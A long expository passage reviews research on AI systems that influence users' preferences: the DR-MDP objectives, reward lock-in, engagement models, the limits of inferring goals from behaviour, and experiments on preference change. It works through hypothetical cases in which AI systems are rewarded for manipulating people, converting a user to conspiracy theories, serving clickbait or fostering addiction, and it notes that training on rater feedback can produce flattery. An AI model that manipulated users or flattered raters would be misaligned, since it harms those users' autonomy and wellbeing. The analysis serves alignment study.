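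Someone could reply that the influenced person has a better life, since everything is worth more to her. This assumes that her scores before and after the change are comparable. Pettigrew's averaging relies on the same assumption, and we can't test it from choices alone.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or ways of deciding which policy is best. Several of the practices similar to these objectives use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward.

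| Objective | What the AI system should do | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise total reward, scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step | Reinforcement learning on clicks in recommender systems |
| Final reward | Maximise total reward, scoring every step by her preferences at the end | Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers |
| Initial reward | Maximise total reward, scoring every step by her preferences at the start | Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations |
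| Natural-shifts reward | Maximise total reward, scoring each step by the preferences she would probably have had by then under inaction | Carroll's earlier work on recommender systems |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward using only policies that leave her preferences to evolve as they would under inaction | None (a new proposal) |
| Myopic reward | Maximise the reward from the next step alone, scored by her current preferences | Most recommender systems in use in 2024 |
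| Privileged reward | Maximise total reward, scoring every step by one preference state that the designer selects | Methods that try to correct for people's cognitive biases |
| ParetoUD | Follow a policy that every reachable preference state scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one state without doing worse for another | None (a new proposal) |

Training a chatbot on human feedback only loosely resembles final reward or myopic reward. It is like final reward if each word counts as a step, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, and like myopic reward if each reply counts as a step, because the training usually rewards only the next reply. The feedback also often comes from paid raters, in which case any incentive is to influence them rather than the eventual users. Flattering answers are consistent with such an incentive, but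 they don't show that raters' preferences changed.

Two more of the paper's examples help distinguish the objectives. Derek, whose story comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, strongly wants to be a poet but never acts on it. His assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate it. In the clickbait example, a reader who trusts a website enjoys a misleading headline more than ordinary news, but it leaves her disillusioned. The table gives the best policy under each objective when Bob starts unconverted and the reader starts out trusting.

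| Objective | Bob, 3 steps | Derek | Reader, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait |
| Final | Convert him | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
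| Privileged | Depends on the state selected | Depends on the state selected | Depends on the state selected |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, since the converted Bob scores that step at 100. The assistant stops pushing Derek at the last step because he then becomes ambitious again, and his ambitious self approves of his time as a poet.

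Natural-shifts reward accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. But if the AI does nothing, Derek stays ambitious and the reader stays trusting, so every step is scored by those preferences, which favour pushing him and showing her clickbait. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all these mistakes, but only because they make the AI do nothing every time, if we count showing the reader ordinary news as doing nothing.

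Privileged reward works if the designer selects the right preference state, but the payoffs and transitions don't determine which state is right. Suppose an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. While tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same structure and payoffs as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences but with the preferences Diana has after exercising. If they are right, no formula that uses only the payoffs and transitions can give the right answer in both cases.

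One could object that the model leaves out the relevant difference, such as whether the system misled Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection but doubt that developers could record every such difference for a system that handles many situations.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward can give the system a reason to stop someone's preferences from changing, although it seems to remove any reason to change them, since later preferences don't affect the score. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function. The best policy is then always to show him conspiracy content. If he lost interest, the system would convert him again and ignore his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every month might not help, because he would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for the same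 content.

In a less extreme case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. If its developers learn his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups on plates, and comes to enjoy whichever task she does more often, as in the habit models. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she can earn more reward if she likes handling onions. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until she starts handling onions and learns to like it. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when adding one would improve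 the team's score, in case she starts to enjoy handling them.

Derek's case shows that initial reward can also favour changing someone's preferences. His original self values a life of poetry highly, but the assistant can give him that life only by turning him into someone who hates it. After the change, he would score each step as a poet at −10, but these scores don't count under initial reward, so the policy would still be best however low they were.

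This resembles the conflict over the potential addict's two rankings. A person who adopts a resolute plan may abandon it when her tastes change, but an AI system could keep carrying it out if she can't switch the system off. This would solve the problem of weak will, but would also hold her to plans she has good reason to give up.

### Shorter and longer horizons

Bob's system has no reason to convert him if it looks only two steps ahead, but a short horizon isn't always safer. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with a short horizon can't learn a strategy that takes longer than that to carry out, and that it has less time to recover the initial loss from changing someone. But they also note that it ignores any harm that appears only later, which can make influence more attractive.

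The clickbait example illustrates the third effect. Suppose ordinary news is worth 2 to a trusting reader and clickbait is worth 3, but clickbait makes whatever she reads next worth 2 less. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait for a trusting reader. Over two steps, news followed by clickbait gives 2 + 3 = 5, while clickbait followed by news gives 3 + 0 = 3. A system with a two-step horizon therefore starts with news and uses clickbait only in the last step, when the plan has no later item that could lose value. If it made a new two-step plan after every step, it would never reach that last step and would always show her news.

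YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender system learn to addict its users, which takes time but then increases its reward for months. Researchers don't yet know to what extent the recommender systems in use have learned such strategies.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that incentives for influence are common under real-time reward if the horizon is long. It covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states, no randomness and two preference states, where the system can change the person once and can't change her back. We compare two long-run averages:

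1. the reward per step that the system can earn after changing her, as her new self scores it
2. the highest reward per step that it can earn without ever changing her, as her original self scores it.

If the first average is higher and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her, because the loss from changing her happens once while the gain grows with every later step.

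Bob's case doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because he returns to his original preferences if the AI does nothing, but the same reasoning applies. If the original Bob scored exposure to conspiracy theories at −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still be better once the horizon reached 113 steps. The original Bob could lower his score further as the horizon grew, but the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and this escalation would have no natural limit.

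It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube picked each video separately, according to how long it expected the user to keep watching during that session. The system looks myopic because it never plans a sequence of videos, but a video's expected watch time depends on what the system will recommend afterwards. When developers retrain the system on data from its latest version, its predictions reflect the recommendations that version made later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

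### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it is unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every reachable preference state scores it at least as high as inaction. This gives each of a person's selves a veto, so ParetoUD doesn't have to choose between them. The idea comes from game theory, where a person accepts a deal only if it leaves her no worse off than walking away.

The rule does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that remaining undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule has an advantage over averaging because it doesn't require comparing the strength of different selves' preferences.

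When selves disagree more sharply, the rule often permits only inaction. Bob's original preferences rule out every policy that might show him conspiracy theories, and Diana's preferences when tired rule out every nudge. Adding a preference state can rule out more policies but can never restore one that another state rules out. Bernheim and Rangel's welfare rule also requires unanimity, so adding a frame can only weaken it. However, when frames disagree, their rule leaves the options unranked, whereas ParetoUD requires the system to do nothing.

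What ParetoUD requires therefore depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If the designers' baseline is a feed that already shows Bob conspiracy theories all the time, the converted Bob would veto any reduction, and ParetoUD would require the system to keep showing them. Researchers have used several baselines for social media feeds, including posts in order of time, random recommendations, a different recommender system and no platform at all, and each gives a different estimate of how much the feed influences people. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the concept is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially cautious if they can't find a sensible baseline.

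A second objection is that θ includes more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state, and define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from her in that state. Her answers depend on her mood, hunger and beliefs as well as her preferences. If Ruth wrongly thinks her recital is next month, a reminder that it is tomorrow changes θ and so counts as influence. Under ParetoUD, her mistaken self could veto the reminder.

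Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs shouldn't normally count as a change in preferences, but doubt that current methods can tell the two apart. A designer could score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. Like other informed-preference accounts, this would face the problem that what she wants may depend on what she learns and in what order.

The preference states also can't score a change from one state to another, so the original Bob can object to the content but can't directly express a wish not to become someone who likes it.

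The paper's proofs and small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every preference state a person could reach and how each action would change that person's state. In practice, developers would have to estimate these things, perhaps by pooling data from people who seem to be in the same state. Their estimates could be badly wrong, but better data would not remove the disagreement between Bob's two selves.

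### From one person to a population

Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem in which an AI system's actions affect both the world and how a person evaluates it. They want a person's preferences to develop coherently, in ways she endorses on reflection and that rest on good evidence. They also want to limit manipulation and support her ability to act for herself. These aims address how a preference changed, which the eight objectives mostly leave out. But they still require a judgement about what counts as manipulation, and that judgement can't be derived from Bob's and Diana's payoffs, because the payoffs are identical.

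*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on this approach to study whole populations. In its model, each person has values V, represented by a list of numbers, and an assistant that keeps an estimate M of those values. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between M and V. The person's values also move towards M by a fraction α of the gap, called the alignment strength, because she relies on the assistant and finds it convincing. Her friends and chance also affect her values, and experience pulls them towards E, the values that work best in current conditions.

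If E moves steadily and we ignore friends and chance, these rules imply that she ends up behind it by

(movement of E per step ÷ w) × (1 + α/λ),

where w is the fraction of the gap between V and E that experience closes at each step. Suppose there is only one value, E moves by 0.01 per step and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, her values trail by 0.1. With an assistant for which α is 0.2, they trail as follows.

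| How fast the assistant updates (λ) | How far her values trail |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 |

This is also a form of lock-in, but its cause differs from Bob's. The assistant keeps drawing her towards her old preferences because it is slow to detect that they have changed, not because holding her back maximises anything. Faster updating helps because experience is also pulling her towards E, whereas nothing outside the system reliably pulls Bob back once he has been converted.

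Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values, whether or not those values suit current conditions. A person's values and her assistant's estimate of them can therefore both fail to keep up with changing conditions while she continues to trust it. The researchers suggest that assistants should adapt α, which sets how strongly they follow their estimates of people's values, instead of keeping it fixed.

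These results depend on the assumption that an assistant draws people towards their past values. Modelling an assistant that often challenged its user, or that drew everyone towards the same views, would require a different equation. The model also assumes that some set of values works best at any given time. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that people should adopt those values, and they note that resisting a social change can be morally necessary.

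## Adding layers, beliefs and presentation to the AI's model of a person

A DR-MDP puts Ruth's beliefs and her preferences into one state, θ, so a reminder about her recital counts as influence. Constructive Alignment, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026, separates beliefs from preferences. It is the most direct attempt to apply the older models of preference to AI, but it reports no experiments and leaves most of its functions and limits for later researchers to specify.

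### A larger state

Kanwal and Tran divide the state at each step t into three parts:

- x_t, the relevant facts about the world
- θ_t, the person's layered preferences
- b_t, her beliefs about the world.

The AI affects x, θ and b through its action, a_t, and through the interaction structure, m_t, which is how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. A transition rule gives the probabilities of their next values.

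Suppose an app suggests to Ruth at eight o'clock that she practise. The suggestion is the action, and the presentation includes whether the suggestion appears as a notification or as one item in a list. The AI's policy selects the action, while designers and institutions determine the presentation. Separating the two lets an analyst ask whether Ruth changed because of what the system learned to recommend or because someone added autoplay. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose wording is both its action and its presentation.

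The preferences in θ have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ruth might want to watch a video, aim to learn a sonata by June, think of herself as a cellist and value achievement, all at the same time.

Beliefs have their own variable, b, so the model treats the reminder about the recital as a change in b and represents any effect on θ separately. But b covers only beliefs about the world, not Ruth's beliefs about her own future preferences, so the model leaves out projection bias and naivety about present bias.

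### What the transfer leaves out

Each part of this state has a counterpart in an older model, but the older models were more specific.

| Part of the sketch | Older model | What the sketch lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in θ | Dual-self models | A rule for which layer controls the person's choice |
| Presentation, m | Frames | The assumption that a frame leaves the outcomes unchanged |
| Change in θ | Habit stock | A definite law of change |
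| Change in θ | Moving ideal points | A fixed scale and shared cases |

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self loses utility when it overrules the short-run self, which lets us predict when Ruth will give in. Kanwal and Tran list her layers but give no rule for predicting this. Their sketch also has no variable for her own actions, so it can't directly represent her decision to lock her phone in the morning.

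Salant and Rubinstein's frames change Ruth's choice but not the available outcomes, so an observer can look for one ranking behind her choices in different frames. In the sketch, presentation can also change θ, so the order of a list today may affect what she wants next month. This is more realistic for an app she uses every day, but her choices in different frames may then come from different rankings.

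The habit stock predicts how quickly an effect should fade once its cause is removed. The sketch, by contrast, allows θ to change in any way, so no observation can contradict it until someone specifies a rule for how θ changes.

Martin and Quinn could compare justices because the justices voted on the same cases, whereas an assistant may show every user something different. Martin and Quinn also had to fix the scale of their ideal points by assumption, and a limit on how far an AI may move θ requires the same assumption. If the limit is 0.5 and we double every number in θ, a shift of 0.4 becomes 0.8 and exceeds the limit, even though Ruth has changed by the same amount.

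### Five conditions on the AI's policy

Kanwal and Tran want the system to improve the person's true well-being over the whole interaction. Nobody can observe true well-being, and a system that estimates it from Ruth's behaviour can also change that behaviour. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow only policies that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The total disagreement between her layers, added up over time, stays below a limit |
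| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by her final preferences θ_T, stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Her average preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options |

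They give formulas for the first four but not for empowerment. For bounded influence, they measure the gap at time t as

d(E[θ_t] under π, E[θ_t] under π₀),

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline, E is an average over everything that might happen and d is a measure of distance. The gap must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay below another.

The first limit applies to the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. If the limit is 0.5, an app may move Ruth by 0.5 in an hour or by 0.01 a day for 50 days. The second limit counts a lasting change again at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget, while a shift of 0.5 that disappears after five steps uses 2.5.

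Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than inaction. If a tutor would move Ruth's preferences by 0.6 towards the cello, an app that left them unchanged would have a gap of 0.6 and exceed a limit of 0.5.

Kanwal and Tran call their conditions meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, for whom a meta-preference belongs to the person whose preferences are at stake. Kanwal and Tran's conditions are instead rules for the AI, and Ruth may not agree with them. For example, she might enrol at a conservatoire because she wants her teachers to change her a great deal.

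Franklin and colleagues also describe preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences are formed. Ruth might be happy to grow fonder of the cello by playing it, but object if her app achieved the same result by secretly making every other activity duller. They cite Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has her new preference. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

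None of the four formulas records this difference directly. The two routes could move Ruth equally far, leave her equally satisfied and add no factual errors. A designer could add a condition based on her preferences about how her preferences change, but the system might be able to change those too.

### Policies that pass the conditions

Bounded influence has a more basic flaw, which is that it averages Ruth's possible preferences before measuring their distance from the baseline. Suppose θ runs from −1, where she cares only about the cello, to +1, where she cares only about computer games. Under the baseline she stays at 0, drawn to both. An app picks cellists or gamers with equal probability and shows her only those until she reaches one of the extremes. Her average preference is still 0, so the distance is 0 and the app passes, although it was certain to move her to an extreme.

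A different distance measure would not help, since the average is the same as the baseline. Designers could instead average the distances from the baseline to each possible outcome, which gives 1. This works here because the baseline has only one outcome. If Ruth might have reached either extreme without the app, designers would also need to know which one she would have reached.

The same app could do well on the other conditions. Whichever extreme Ruth reaches, she may look back with approval, and her wants, goals and values will now agree. The app can also avoid adding factual errors by selectively showing her accurate material. Empowerment might rule out the coin toss, because the system should be unsure at the start what she wants, but without a formula for empowerment we can't tell how much it would protect her.

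Reflective endorsement is especially weak on its own, because the AI may have shaped the final self who does the judging. If a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the converted Bob will endorse what it did, as he would under the final-reward objective. Two other conditions would probably stop this system, since it changes Bob's average preferences a lot and gives him false beliefs. The conditions therefore protect people better together. Kanwal and Tran also mention judging the history over a period instead of at one date, which would help if the period began before the AI had much influence.

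A person can become more coherent by losing a worthy value. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works for money to support their family, but whose longer hours undermine that commitment. Kanwal and Tran would restore coherence by changing the goal of earning more. But the measures of disagreement they suggest are symmetric, so the person could score just as well by no longer caring about the family.

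The score can also improve if Ruth cares less about everything. Suppose her goal favours practising over videos by 1 unit and her urge favours videos by 1 unit. Under the logit formula, the goal alone would make her practise 73 per cent of the time and the urge alone 27 per cent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two layers, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, is about 0.11. If the app halves the strength of both layers, the divergence falls to 0.03, although the goal and the urge still favour opposite choices.

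Designers could forbid changes to the deeper layers, but they would have to decide that those layers deserve protection. Ruth's deepest commitment, for example, may be the one her father shamed her into. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their conditions are the only correct ones, and they accept that limiting intervention isn't enough when a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination.

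### Users who watch more than they want

Models of online platforms are narrower, but they specify which layer controls behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with a deliberate system and an impulsive one. The deliberate system wants n items on average, gets a value V from each and gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, the impulsive system makes her go straight on to the next with probability M, which they call the content's moreishness.

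Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until an item fails to hold the impulsive system. On average,

session length = n + M/(1 − M)

utility = n(V − W) − W × M/(1 − M).

The deliberate system foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. Suppose Ruth wants 10 videos on average, V is 2 and W is 1.

| Moreishness, M | Videos watched | Utility |
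|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her sessions are longest when M is about 0.91, where they last 20 videos and give her no utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user indifferent between using the platform and staying away. If the platform makes its content even slightly more moreish, she quits altogether.

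The platform could also get sessions of 20 videos by finding content that isn't moreish but that Ruth wants twice as much of. Her utility would then be 20 instead of 0. A platform that sees only how long she stays can't tell these cases apart, even if it wants to make her happy. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

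Removing all moreishness isn't always best either, because more moreish content may also be better. Suppose V rises from 2 to 2.4 as M goes from 0 to 1. Ruth's utility is then highest, at 11, when M is 0.5. But maximising engagement would still raise M to about 0.93, where her utility is zero.

The model assumes that the deliberate system has authority, as Shefrin and Thaler's model does for the planner. Preferences also don't change in the model, so Ruth may stay too long tonight, but she will want the same things tomorrow as she did today. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast the model with theories of addiction, in which past use affects later utility.

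### How far ahead a user must look

Users can also try to train the algorithm. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), the deliberate system controls whether the user accepts each recommendation, and the impulsive system controls how long she then stays. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers the user's type from what she accepts and refuses.

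Suppose an app can recommend cello lessons, worth 5 to Ruth, or funny clips, which are worth 4 but hold her attention twice as long. Most users like the clips best, so the app starts with those. If she accepts them, she gets 4 every time. If she refuses the first one, she gets nothing for that step, but the app learns that she is unusual and recommends lessons from then on. With a discount factor of δ per recommendation, accepting is worth 4/(1 − δ) and refusing is worth 5δ/(1 − δ). She should refuse only if δ is above 0.8.

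Shirali measures foresight by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 recommendations when δ is 0.8. In general, the user steers the algorithm only if her horizon is longer than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is her reward from the content she prefers and r(a) is her reward from the tempting content. If the clips were worth 4.5, Ruth would have to look 10 recommendations ahead. If she falls short, she accepts everything and the algorithm in effect trains her. The burden is heaviest when the two kinds of content are almost equally good, so each clip costs her little, but over 1,000 recommendations even a difference of 1 adds up to 1,000 units.

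This result applies when other users' tastes push the algorithm strongly towards clips, so Ruth's ability to steer it depends partly on them. If enough people shared her interests, the app would recommend lessons from the start and she would need no special foresight.

It can help to give Ruth a button that signals disinterest but lowers her payoff by 0.5. If she presses it, she can watch almost half of the clips and still refuse enough to make lessons the better choice for the app. Her payoff in the first step rises from 0 to about 1.5, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button works because pressing it lowers a person's payoff, so people who really like the clips have no reason to press it.

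Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm knows their strategies. If months of watching clips gave Ruth a habit that raised the clips' value to her from 4 to 4.8, she would need to look 25 recommendations ahead instead of 5. An app that strengthened her habit could therefore become harder for her to steer. This effect appears only in a model with both layers and preference change.

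### Are preferences the wrong object?

Some critics think that adding parts to θ misses the main problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. Ruth may rank practising above videos because she loves the music or because she is afraid of her teacher. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but if fear is the reason, it may change when the teacher retires.

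Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides. If she can't weigh two values against each other, the model leaves them unranked.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to attempts to repair preferences. Excluding suspect choices, or asking what a person would prefer if fully informed, requires a judgement that can't be derived from the preferences. The criticism also applies to Constructive Alignment, whose limits and baseline depend on such judgements.

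Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. In one example, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot to interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. They asked what people would pay attention to when choosing a reply, and looked for criteria such as kindness or compassion rather than slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

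We can tell Bob from Diana by their reasons, though not by their payoffs. Diana might explain that exercise gives her energy for things she already cares about, while Bob might cite a false claim. Edelman and colleagues also offer a partial account of what makes a change in values good. A new value can improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission, or by settling when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to.

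This is an advantage over measuring how far θ has moved. But to choose an action, an AI system must still predict how it will affect Ruth's values. If θ stored her reasons instead of her rankings, the system would need a transition rule for reasons. Kanwal and Tran, who leave open how to represent θ, complain that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what coherent values should look like but gives no mechanism for producing them. Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

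Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't resolve the problem of genuine changes in people's values. They would align an AI assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which lets people's values develop in acceptable ways but doesn't manipulate people. Applying this standard requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to do so.

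An AI system that asks people for their reasons can also influence those reasons. Edelman and colleagues warn that in a long conversation, it becomes hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from suggestions she accepted. They make this point as a criticism of systems that store values as plain text, but it applies equally to a chatbot that interviews people about their values. If the chatbot suggests to Ruth that she practises out of self-respect, she may adopt that reason because it sounds right, and give it sincerely the next time someone asks.

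## Telling preference change from noise, and measuring what AI changes

A DR-MDP assumes that the designer knows a person's preference state and how it changes. In practice, someone has to infer both from the person's behaviour. Suppose Ruth practised most evenings in May, used a new assistant throughout June, and now watches videos most evenings. Her preferences may have changed, but a false belief, a mistake or a new frame could produce the same behaviour.

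| What changed | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief: she thinks her recital is off | Tell her that it is still on | She practises again |
| A mistake: she taps the first suggestion without thinking | Make her wait a minute before choosing | She practises again |
| The frame: the assistant lists videos first | Restore the old order | She practises again |
| Her preference | All three of the above | She still watches videos |

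These tests are useful but imperfect. News about the recital may change what Ruth wants as well as what she believes, and a minute's wait also changes how the choice is framed.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no amount of behavioural data can solve this problem without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. If Ruth watches videos every evening, both of these descriptions fit:

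- She wants to watch videos, and always does what she wants most.
- She wants to practise, and always does what she wants least.

Observing another thousand evenings would not tell the two descriptions apart, because they predict the same behaviour on every one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Noise doesn't remove the problem. In the logit model, Ruth watches videos 73 per cent of the time if she values them 1 unit more than practising, and also if she values practising 1 unit more and the formula has a minus sign in front of her utilities.

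Preferring the simplest description that fits doesn't reliably rule out silly ones like the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and some of the silliest descriptions are about as short as any can be. One is a perfectly rational Ruth whose only goal is to do whatever Ruth does. Reversing both her goal and her planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. A believable account of Ruth is probably longer, because it has to specify her particular weaknesses.

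People guess each other's goals fairly well despite this result because they bring assumptions to the task. We might assume that Ruth's regret is a sign of a mistake, that she chooses better when rested and informed, or that she usually means what she says. More data help only once we make some assumption of this kind. Otherwise even interviewing her doesn't help, since a strange enough planner could also explain her answers. Bernheim and Rangel needed a similar judgement when they deleted suspect choices.

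An observer could also learn a person's errors from tasks in which her goal is already known, such as a game with a fixed score, and then look for the same errors in other tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in 2019. The method works only if she makes the same kinds of error in both sets of tasks.

### Assuming a bias and working backwards

In work published in 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already shown how to use Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants, under the specific assumption that she might discount hyperbolically and might hold false beliefs.

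In one example, someone walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of the same doughnut shop. On her way to the café, she passes close to the far branch and goes into it. If doughnuts were her goal, she should have gone to the near branch. Her route makes sense if she planned to eat at the café and gave in when the doughnuts were a few steps away. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

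Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the walker likes doughnuts, and a 10 per cent chance that she prefers the café but is naive about temptation. A doughnut lover would end up at the far branch through carelessness on 10 per cent of walks, while the naive walker would end up there on 60 per cent. After one walk that ends there, the probability that she prefers the café rises from 10 to 40 per cent. After two, it is 80 per cent. A program that allowed only for random error would have counted both walks as evidence that she wants doughnuts.

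Evans and his co-authors compared their program's conclusions with those of human observers and found broad agreement. This is evidence that people make similar assumptions about each other, but not that the assumptions are true. The program can compare only the explanations it has been given. If the walker likes the street with the far branch, and nobody included that possibility, the program will infer a weakness she doesn't have.

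### Kidney patients and unsteady answers

Evans's walker has fixed preferences. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for changes over time in people's preferences on a moral question. They showed participants pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

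Participants could do up to five sessions, up to three days apart. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 people who started, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Those who stayed may well have been more careful than those who left.

On the repeated pairs, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers, depending on the pair, differed from the participant's usual answer. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, and if they took more facts into account.

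People can give inconsistent answers without changing their minds, as in Converse's dispute with Achen about surveys. Random errors should cause as many contradictions between answers given ten minutes apart as between answers given ten days apart, whereas a real change should make answers differ more between sessions than within one.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often two sessions' models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

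stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would give 50, stability is 0.6. Some instability is inevitable, because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of how much weight someone puts on eight facts. But this estimation error should be the same whether sessions are one day or ten days apart, and stability fell slightly as the gap grew (the correlation was −0.12). This suggests a small amount of real change.

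The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure, which gave 147 people who were steady on both and 153 who were unsteady on both. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group. The difference was 5 points for the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model did worse than the individual networks for every group.

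We can learn little about AI from part of this difference, because if a person departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model with a fixed prediction will be wrong at least that often. Errors in the unsteady group also grew with time, which is better evidence of change. Models trained on the first, third or fourth session did worse the further ahead they had to predict. The trend for the second session narrowly missed statistical significance.

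Even where the change was clear, it was hard to interpret. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired of reading about kidney patients, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

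### What changes after talking to an AI

Nobody was trying to influence the participants in the kidney research. When an AI system might be influencing people, we need to distinguish between what they say, what they do, and what they still want once the influence has stopped. Most experiments so far measure what people say.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a study in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One had no information about the person, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

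People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on. In the group without personalisation, average closeness rose from about 3.9 to 4.5. Closeness rose at much the same rate in the other groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence. By the end, participants in general were also more willing to say that it is acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot or seek friendship from one. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute several changes to repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

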